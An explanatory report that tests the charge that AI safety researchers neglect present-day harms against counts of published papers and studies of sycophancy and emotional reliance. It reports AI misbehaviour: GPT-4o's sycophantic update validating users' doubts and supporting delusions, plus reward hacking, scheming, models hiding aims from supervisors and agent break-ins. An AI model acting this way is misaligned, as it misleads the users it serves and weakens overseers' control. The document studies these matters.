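# Do AI Safety Researchers Neglect Present-Day AI Harms? The Charge Checked Against Their Published Work

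## The charge, and the five claims inside it

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Many researchers in the field worry most about systems more capable than today's, which might help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Their critics argue that this worry comes at the expense of people AI is already hurting. This argument, the distraction charge, has appeared in academic papers, magazine columns and an editorial in the journal *Nature*.

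Present-day harm is harm that deployed AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or groups. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the example of a deployed health algorithm that under-referred Black patients. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is its most extreme form and includes human extinction. A researcher could interview the victims of a present-day harm, but a catastrophic risk has no victims yet, and people disagree widely about its probability.

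### Who the two groups are

Some safety researchers work inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they test and adjust their employers' products. Others work for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests new models before release, but only if their developers agree. Anthropic refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Still others work at nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the Future of Life Institute, or in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

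Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into an engineering agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Roytburg and Miller also say that the field was heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing extinction as a long-term moral priority.

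AI ethics is research on discrimination, privacy, accountability and other effects of AI on people and groups. According to Silva and Oduro, it grew out of studies that documented discrimination by deployed systems in face analysis, health care and web search. Its best-known venue is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The field includes computer scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars.

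The two groups tend to explain the same failure differently. Suppose a hiring system keeps rejecting qualified women. A safety researcher is likely to ask how the designers mis-specified the system's objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past decisions supplied the training data, who profits from the system, and where a rejected applicant can appeal. Both sets of questions seem worth asking, and the groups' interests overlap. Both dislike models whose inner workings nobody can see, and both want people to be able to supervise machines. But they seldom write together. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors at twelve conferences, about 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Each group is also irritated with the other. Some engineers, for example, complain that ethicists' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too loose to build into a model.

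### How the quarrel came into the open

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of ever-larger language models that became a standard reference in AI ethics. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its footnotes, which annoyed Bender and her co-authors, who disliked the letter. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, raised the prospect of machine-made propaganda and lost jobs, and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them.

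Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors on the paper replied within days through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They accused the letter's signatories of ignoring three harms already under way: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", the rapid growth of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in moral choices now, and warned against being distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

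The reply was not quite fair about synthetic media. The signatories had asked for watermarks to distinguish real content from artificial, and for legal liability when AI causes harm, and DAIR's writers noted that they agreed about the watermarks. The letter does omit exploited workers and data taken for training.

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentioned the need to address harms "already being felt across the world", and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks, but none of this was in the signed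 sentence. The same month, two Oxford scholars, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people the technology affects today.

*Nature*'s editors took the critics' side in June, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), from the Cambridge centres that study such risks, replied with *Nature and the Machines*. They found it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. They also argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to declare extinction improbable enough. This is a fair reply to someone who wants the subject dropped,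 but it does not answer a critic who only wants a larger share of the effort to go to present-day harm. In August, Brauner and Chan, two younger safety researchers, came closer to that critic in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which argued for discussing present harms too, partly because fixing them could help to prevent an extinction threat.

The dispute flared up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had helped build the models as a pretraining researcher, but safety staff publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, the company's lead on scalable oversight, wrote that developers believe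 their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected similar statements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Critics answered much as they had in 2023. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, a column in The Nation, argued that speculation about runaway machines helps people avoid thinking about machines that obey. Its example was Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, produced lists of people for the Israeli military to kill in Gaza. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made existing harms worse. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026), Gebru called the extinction claims overblown and described what was happening as "regulatory capture", meaning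 that companies were steering the rules that should bind them.

The critics disagree with one another. The Nation's columnist conceded that researchers' fears "can't be completely dismissed as fearmongering" and wanted AI companies nationalised. The same magazine also published a piece with the opposite emphasis, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which took that summer's break-ins by AI agents as grounds for alarm. Critics can also make the distraction charge without accusing anyone of bad faith. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology considers the extinction warnings sincere, but wrong and counterproductive. It observed that the break-ins, which had actually happened, drew far less coverage than Coxon's prediction.

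### The five claims

Someone who accuses safety researchers of neglecting present-day harm may be making any of five claims. Each can be true or false regardless of the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The output claim is that safety researchers publish little on present-day harms. Silva and Oduro make it on the strength of some 69,000 conference papers. Publication records can test it, given an agreed way of deciding which papers belong to safety.
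- The agenda claim is that safety institutions rank such harms low. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy naming the dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards, and most, Silva and Oduro note, contain no trigger for racial discrimination. A company could publish a good deal on bias and still never delay a product because of it.
- The money claim is that the field's funders pay for other things. Silva and Oduro attribute part of AI safety's rise to "monetary influence". Grant records and budgets are the evidence here, where funders disclose them.
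- The ranking claim is that leading voices call present-day harms less important, as Hinton did when he told a magazine that superior digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.
- The displacement claim is that all this takes attention away from people whom AI is harming. Mittelstadt and Wachter's "disservice" is a version of it, and so is Marcus's complaint.

Displacement is the hardest of the five claims to establish because it is about cause and effect. Publication lists, budgets and interviews show only what researchers did and said. A critic would also have to show that victims of present-day harm would have received more help if fewer people had talked about extinction. Roytburg and Miller explain the reasoning behind the claim, which is that talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to unlikely disasters is taken from something else.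 Price and Connelly deny that concern works like this. Both could be right about different resources. A researcher who spends a year on one problem can't spend it on another, and a grant goes to one applicant. Public concern about AI, however, might grow in total, so that alarm about extinction brings more attention to bias and fraud, or the most frightening story might take attention away from the others.

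The other claims can also be true or false independently of each other. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote a long research agenda on extinction that left out many other social problems with AI. They acknowledged the omission and said it was not a judgment of how much those problems matter. A critic may count the omission as a gap in output, but it is poor evidence for the ranking claim.

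### What counts as safety, and as neglect

Whether the charge holds depends a good deal on how broadly AI safety is defined. The narrow definition covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. It includes, for example, a test of whether an advanced model hides its aims from the people supervising it. The broad definition adds robustness, reliability and everyday failures, so a study of why a driverless car misreads a dirty road sign would also count.

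Some philosophers would go further. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the view that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research, and that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with the rest of the field. The paper argues about which concept of AI safety would be best to have. It starts by admitting that safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

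The choice of definition can settle the output claim before anyone counts a paper. If all work on AI harm counts as safety work, then everyone who publishes on bias is a safety researcher, and safety researchers publish on bias constantly. If work on bias counts as ethics instead, safety researchers can hardly publish on it at all. Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition. Their rules assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics, and they grant that the separation they find is therefore partly "true by construction". So they added measures that do not depend on the label, such as the words each paper uses for the harm. They defend the narrow definition by arguing that developers use it when deciding which risks require action.

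"Neglect" has three senses. If an imaginary institute has published 100 papers and none concerns fraud with cloned voices, its neglect of that harm is absolute. If five concern fraud and sixty concern deceptive AI, the neglect is relative, because the institute has published less on fraud than on another subject. Neglect is proportional when the institute has published less than the size of the harm warrants. Five papers might be too few for a crime that ruins thousands of people, or they might be plenty if banks and police already have the problem under control.

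Critics most often seem to mean proportional neglect, which is the sense of the charge that a count of papers does least to settle. The judgment depends heavily on how likely a person thinks disaster is. In a world of eight billion people, Hubinger's figure of 10% gives 800 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000. Someone who accepts the first figure will think almost any present-day harm is over-studied compared with extinction, and someone who accepts the second will think the reverse, even if both are looking at the same list of publications. People who reject this arithmetic and hold that those suffering now should come first will not accept either answer.

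Another category, dual-motive work, complicates the counting. This is research on a failure in today's systems that researchers also study for what it can tell them about future ones. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan may cost its user a pension. A researcher may study sycophancy for that reason, and also because a system that has learned to please the people judging it might later learn to deceive them.

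Critch and Krueger made the general case for such work. Driverless cars endanger individual lives now, and a solution that still held for much more powerful systems would also serve existential safety. Problems of fairness and accountability threaten few people's physical safety today, but they could become matters of survival if AI gained far more influence over how the world runs. Critch and Krueger also warned that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security.

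Critics reasonably worry that a team focused on future machines may measure sycophancy on a set of test questions and never speak to anyone whom a chatbot has misled. But the work should still count as research on present-day harm, even if the team had a second reason for doing it. A researcher may also work on both concerns over a career. Griffin reports in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* that Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, had worked both on sycophancy and on whether AI might enable bioweapons.

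A hypothetical researcher, Dr Lind, shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. She works on a company's safety team and has published six papers in three years: four on sycophancy, based on conversations with actual users, and two on how swindlers get chatbots to write convincing scam messages. When a radio presenter asks what frightens her most, she answers that extinction matters more than anything a chatbot is doing to people now. That answer makes the ranking claim true of her, but her papers make the output claim false, even if every one of them had a second motive. Her employer may have no rule that would delay a model for flattering people, in which case the agenda claim would be true of the company but not of her. Her salary might come from a donor who cares only about catastrophe, or from the company's ordinary revenue. As for displacement, if the next morning's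 newspapers led with her remark, only the editors could say whether they dropped a story about pensioners who lost their savings to make room for it.

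## What counts of published papers show

The output claim should be the easiest of the five to check, because conference papers are public and a language model can read tens of thousands of abstracts at little cost. Several teams have counted safety papers, but their results look contradictory. Depending on the study, AI safety is mostly about classifiers that fail on noisy data, mostly about training chatbots with human feedback, or hardly about people at all. Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams chose which papers to collect and what to call safety.

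### How Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers

In the most detailed count, from November 2026, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Their main interest was how rarely safety papers deal with race. Seven of the conferences, four on machine learning in general and three on language processing, are the "mainstream" venues. The other three specialise in ethics and society and account for 2.5% of the papers.

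A DeepSeek language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, under the narrow definition; ethics, covering harms that AI does to people and groups; reliability, meaning robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models; and everything else. Silva and Oduro told the model to keep doubtful cases as ethics or safety, because only the papers it kept would get a second reading. It kept 8,374 papers, about one in eight.

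In the second stage, another version of the model reread those abstracts, following instructions about 4,100 words long. It scored whether the ethics or safety concern was a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal. The study dropped papers in which the concern was a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each of these, the model recorded the main topic, the methods, the kind of evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups. A single sentence about such harm was enough, but general talk of "harmful content" did not count, and neither did catastrophic risk on its own.

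To test these labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper, 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, and 85% of the time on whether the abstract mentioned harm to people. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, since two readers who say "yes" to nearly everything will agree nearly always. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

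kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when the readers do no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The keep-or-drop decision scored 0.89 and the mention of harm 0.70, which are good results. The judgement of centrality scored only 0.46, even though its raw agreement was 85%, the same as for the mention of harm. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement on harm but about 72% on centrality, because most papers passed the centrality test.

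One of the two authors then judged all 131 labels on which the models had disagreed, and agreed with the study's own label in 96 cases. On whether to keep or drop a paper, however, the study's model was right in only 12 of 30 disagreements. In the other 18 it kept papers it should have dropped, an error the instructions made more likely. The only human judge was an author, and nobody looked for papers that both models had got wrong, so the exact number of safety papers is fairly uncertain. But the growth from year to year is too large for classification errors to explain.

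Silva and Oduro's reliance on titles and abstracts matters more. A team that discusses a chatbot's victims on page six but not in the abstract counts as not having mentioned them. The corpus is also limited to peer-reviewed conference papers, which leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish a great deal.

### Ethics publishing grew, but more slowly

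By this count, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers the ten conferences accepted. The steepest rise was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. A separate 2026 classification of 55,794 papers, covering only the three largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), showed a similar trend. Safety's share there was 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% at the two 2026 conferences held by then. Both counts used a DeepSeek model and a similar set of four classes, so they are not fully independent.

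The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, when it should have fallen if safety had pushed ethics out of the journals and conferences. The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, so the share of papers on ethics is a fairer measure, and it rose too. Silva and Oduro describe this share as staying between 5% and 7%, but by their yearly totals it was 4.6% in 2020 and 6.0% in 2025. Ethics papers did fall as a share of the two fields combined, from nine out of ten in 2020 to slightly under half in 2025.

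A critic would expect to find the damage at mainstream venues, since papers at ethics conferences mostly reach people who already care. In 2025 the mainstream venues published 836 ethics papers and 1,255 safety papers, or 4.2% and 6.4% of the papers they accepted. Silva and Oduro's totals suggest that the ethics share was higher in 2025 than in 2020, although they write that it "fell to" 4.2%. The specialist ethics conferences published only 138 papers in 2020, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers, and probably not many more, must have appeared at mainstream venues. That is roughly 3% of what those venues accepted, so any fall to 4.2% must have started from a peak in the years between.

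The publication record gives little support to the idea that safety research has shrunk ethics research. It can't rule out that ethics research would have grown faster without the safety boom, given the same pool of reviewers and doctoral students. The overall trend may also hide differences between kinds of ethics work. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while work on accountability, governance and the participation of affected people appears mostly at the specialist venues. A critic who cares about those subjects could reasonably be unimpressed by growth in papers on privacy-preserving training.

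### Mentioning a harm is different from studying it

Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, 246 (11.3%) mention harm to people, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Critics can fairly quote this comparison, but part of the gap follows from the definitions, which classify most papers that focus on such harm as ethics. The rule about "harmful content" lowers the safety figure further. "Harmful" is the most common harm word in safety abstracts, and a team that stops a chatbot from writing fraudulent emails may well describe its result as fewer harmful outputs, which would not count as a mention of harm to people. On the other hand, a paper on the geometry of neural networks could be counted because of one opening sentence about misuse.

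Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, had as their main topic one of the four subjects closest to catastrophe: scheming and deception by models (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), methods for controlling a model that its operators do not trust (2) and biological risk (1). A defender of the field might be tempted to compare these with the 246 papers on present harms, which would make safety researchers seem to write about present harms nearly nine times as often as about catastrophe.

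The two counts are not comparable because a paper is included in the 28 only if catastrophe-related work is its main subject, while one sentence is enough to include it in the 246. A fair test would apply the same rule to both. It could count every abstract that mentions catastrophe, but Silva and Oduro did not record that. Or it could count safety papers whose main subject is a harm to people. Their closest topic is "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", with 91 papers, but only about a quarter of those abstracts mention harm to people. The share represented by the 28 papers is also not very stable. In the classification of the three machine-learning conferences, the same four subjects account for 101 of 2,328 safety papers, or 4.3%, which is still small but more than three times as large.

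Most of the remaining papers concern how models behave in general. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes up 35% of the safety papers. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, makes up 19%, and training methods for alignment make up 18%. It is often impossible to tell which harm such work is meant to address. A technique for finding where a model stores information about a user might help someone detect bias in a loan system next year, or deception in a much stronger system later. In 37% of safety papers, the abstract describes no harm at all. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 22% of red-teaming abstracts.

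The topics of safety papers changed as companies released chatbots to the public. Work on interpretability and other ways of understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The share of abstracts that mention harm to people barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025, though one might have expected the shift in topics to lead abstracts to mention users more.

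The critics' best evidence in this study may be about methods, since it depends less on the wording of abstracts. Silva and Oduro found that about 1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers. They also found that 0.8% of safety papers draw on deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers, and 0.4% audit a system, compared with 4.9%. These methods are uncommon in ethics papers too, and more than two thirds of those papers also rely on automated measurements. But safety papers at these conferences almost never contain evidence from people who have used the system being studied. Companies hold such evidence in their usage logs and complaint files, but little of it reaches a conference.

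### Why the counts disagree

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), gives the broadest picture of the field. They searched two large indexes of academic literature for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also traced papers through citations, which brought the total to nearly 2,800 candidates, and kept 383 after reading them. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors that arise when data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included the few papers on existential risk. They concluded that the published research does not fit the popular image of a field preoccupied with human extinction.

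That conclusion holds for the papers they found, but it depends heavily on the search terms. A search for "robust" returns many papers about robustness, most of them by engineers who may not consider themselves safety researchers. Also, not every practical problem is a present-day harm. A classifier can lose three points of accuracy on blurred photographs without hurting anyone. The review is also out of date, because its search closed on 1 November 2023 and 85% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus appeared in 2024 and 2025.

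Roytburg and Miller, who had to define the two fields for their study of collaboration, also used a broad definition, which counted both robustness and interpretability as safety. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a Google model to check whether each paper's main contribution belonged to one of the fields, which left 6,442 papers.

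Because the two studies covered many of the same conferences, Silva and Oduro could match 4,317 papers and compare their labels. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, 81% kept that label under the newer scheme. Of those they had labeled safety, only 27% did, while 31% moved to reliability and 32% to general machine learning. Researchers in this area seem to more or less agree on what an ethics paper is, but what counts as a safety paper may depend heavily on the definition used.

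Two other studies covered particular institutions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on improving human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Three were on power-seeking by AI systems, and none were on controlling untrusted models. The review included only research relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse and excluded work on the risks of systems already in use, so the absence of present-day harms from the sample isn't evidence of neglect. Even so, the sample consisted largely of methods that also make today's chatbots more helpful and less offensive.

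In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a question closer to the critics'. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. These words appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and universities had come to do most of the research on bias.

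The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those that merely make models better at something, so it does not mean that 96% of company safety research ignores these uses. The keyword search would also miss a paper that described flattery in other words. And Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which contain much of their product testing. Even so, after adjusting for shared authorship, they found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers, out of thousands, on sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness or reward hacking. Their sample ended in March 2025, so it too describes an earlier period.

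The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has one of the widest definitions of AI safety research. It counts a paper if the work bears directly on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects.

Two hypothetical papers show how the schemes differ. The first shows that chatbots trained on human ratings tend to agree with users' mistaken opinions. The second shows that an image classifier misreads dirty road signs, and offers a general remedy. The table gives the most likely result under each scheme.

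| Scheme | Sycophancy paper | Road-sign paper |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Safety, probably as alignment training | Reliability, so neither safety nor ethics |
| Classification of three machine-learning conferences | Safety or truthfulness, depending on the abstract | Probably reliability |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety, if a keyword such as "honesty" appears | Safety, if a keyword such as "out-of-distribution" appears |
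| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 review | Safety, as a lack of control over the system's goals | Safety, as noise and outliers |
| Delaney and colleagues | Honest AI or human feedback, if relevant to large-scale risk | Robustness, if relevant to large-scale risk |
| Strauss and colleagues | A deployment risk by the written definition, often alignment in practice | Outside the sample, unless it involves a generative model |
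| ETO | Safety | Safety |

The road-sign paper counts as safety research in some rows and is left out of others. So many papers of that type appeared before chatbots that including or excluding them can change the whole profile of the field. Silva and Oduro leave the paper out because their rules treat robustness as safety for language models but as reliability for narrow vision systems. They would have counted it if it had tested a chatbot with cleverly worded prompts instead of a classifier with dirty signs.

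Almost every scheme counts the sycophancy paper as safety research, but not necessarily as work on a present-day harm. Silva and Oduro would count it as such only if the abstract mentioned people whom the flattery had hurt. Strauss and colleagues' definition of deployment risks explicitly names sycophancy, but their model classified several well-known sycophancy papers under alignment and other headings. They noticed this and counted such papers separately. The example suggests that counts of work on present-day harms tend to miss dual-motive papers, because authors who want to know why a model flatters people write about training, and classifiers rely on the authors' descriptions.

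### Most safety papers come from outside the safety community

Critics aim the charge at the community around the large AI companies, the specialist nonprofits and their funders. Researchers can count papers by topic, regardless of who wrote them, or by affiliation, which means checking whether the authors or funders belong to that community. The large studies of conference papers are topic counts, but readers on both sides tend to quote them as though they described the community.

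The team that classified the three machine-learning conferences searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 papers, roughly a quarter, had a verified link. The proportion has fallen as the field has grown, from five of nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of affiliations, and its list can't have been complete, but neither gap is large enough to raise the share from a quarter to more than half.

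This weakens much of what people infer from the 11.3%. Suppose a quarter of the 2,182 safety papers in the study by Silva and Oduro, or about 550, also came from the safety community. That community's own rate could then be anywhere from zero, if it wrote none of the 246 abstracts that mention harm to people, to around 45%, if it wrote all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published totals aren't enough to work out the true rate.

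A comment from inside the community points the same way. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and ended up with a database of nearly 4,000. Its author thought most of these were written by academics building careers and did little to reduce the odds of catastrophe. This is a newcomer's impression, and the post offers no measurements to support it. Still, the author is worried about extinction and complains that the safety literature neglects it, while critics fault much the same literature for neglecting present-day harms.

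Counting papers by affiliation also has problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 publications from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from Google DeepMind's. Safety's share had been falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. The author classified everything from titles alone, and warned that a short blog post and a long paper count equally. More importantly for the claim about output, the only categories were safety, capabilities and other, which don't distinguish a post on suicide prevention from one on rogue AI. The samples used by Delaney and colleagues and by Strauss and colleagues are also based on affiliation, but with an employer. Many people at Microsoft or Meta who publish on reliability have no connection with the safety community.

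*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closest to counting papers by both subject and community. It compares 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, all retrieved by July 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended their earlier collection of safety papers with papers and preprints from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, which made it much more representative of the people critics have in mind. The results were also closer to the critics' view. They showed that ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from possible future AI capabilities. The two groups overlapped on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

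This is decent evidence of relative neglect, but the result depends partly on which 35 laboratories and researchers were chosen. One of the two authors assigned the risk categories, using titles and abstracts. The comparison is between broad tendencies, so a substantial minority of safety papers could still address present harms.

### The two camps seldom meet, though the gap is narrower than it looks

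Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field. It rated 95.4% of papers as doing so hardly or not at all. Only 163 papers did more, and 32 of those were openly hostile. Ethics papers were more often hostile, while safety papers more often acknowledged the other side politely and moved on, or tried to combine the two sets of concerns. Most technical papers on any subject ignore neighbouring disciplines, so the 95.4% figure is less damning than it sounds. An author can also study fraud or discrimination thoroughly without mentioning the dispute between safety and ethics.

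Roytburg and Miller's collaboration figures need similar care. Their headline result is that 83.1% of ties between co-authors stay within one camp, which is higher than the figure for either safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%). The many ties among authors who belong to neither camp may explain the difference. The network includes only people with at least two papers in the sample, and 51% of them are "mixed", meaning their work contains keywords from both lists. One stray keyword is enough for that label, so the figure doesn't show that half the field is interdisciplinary. The lists also put jailbreaks under safety and deepfakes under ethics, so a safety researcher who writes one paper on each counts as mixed even without working with anyone new.

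Roytburg and Miller also measured what share of author pairs a chain of five co-authorships could connect. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled at random, which is a real but moderate separation. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure an ethics researcher was slightly easier to link to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

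## Sycophancy, manipulation and emotional reliance

Much of safety teams' research on how chatbots affect their users has appeared outside conferences, most of it since the spring of 2025. Some studies involved thousands of people, and others draw on records of actual use.

The research deals with three harms. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job and open a café. The chatbot is sycophantic if it praises a hopeless plan because he seems keen on it. Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by illegitimate means such as deception or pressure, for example by inventing sales figures to push him towards a particular franchise. Emotional reliance begins when he needs the chatbot for comfort or reassurance, feels distressed without it, or stops ringing his brother, and it can develop even if every answer he gets is honest.

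Persuasion is not harmful in itself. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with true and relevant facts has done nothing illegitimate. Research on persuasion therefore bears on manipulation only if the researchers also examine how the chatbot persuaded people.

### Flattery before and after the GPT-4o failure

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on people's ratings of its answers. In 2023 a team at Anthropic reported that this can teach a model to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy, because people tend to like being told they are right.

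Two years later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users had posted examples of it supporting delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

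OpenAI's explanation was close to the account the Anthropic team had already published. The company had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" signals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI also admitted that it had launched the update even though some of its expert testers had raised concerns, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

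AISI later studied which features of a user's message trigger sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They had a language model rewrite each question in ten other ways, as a plain statement, a belief or a firm conviction, which gave 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum score of 15.

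Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. When the prompt expressed the same content as a statement, belief or conviction, the score was 24 percentage points higher on average. It rose with the user's apparent certainty, and it was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Dubois and colleagues found that telling the model not to be sycophantic helped, but telling it to turn the user's message into a question before answering helped more. Having a separate model do the rewriting worked best. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a public summary from April 2026, recommends that developers instruct models to turn users' messages into questions and that users simply ask questions.

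This advice is useful and easy to follow, but all the evidence for it comes from AI models, with no chatbot users taking part. The questions had no correct answers, so a high score indicates an ingratiating manner, not that anyone was misled. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were both among the models tested and used as judges. Sonnet judged much more harshly than GPT-5. The analysis adjusts for this, but human graders would have been a good check.

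### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

The largest study of actual use covers nearly all of these problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, wanted to know how often a conversation might leave people with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They called this "situational disempowerment".

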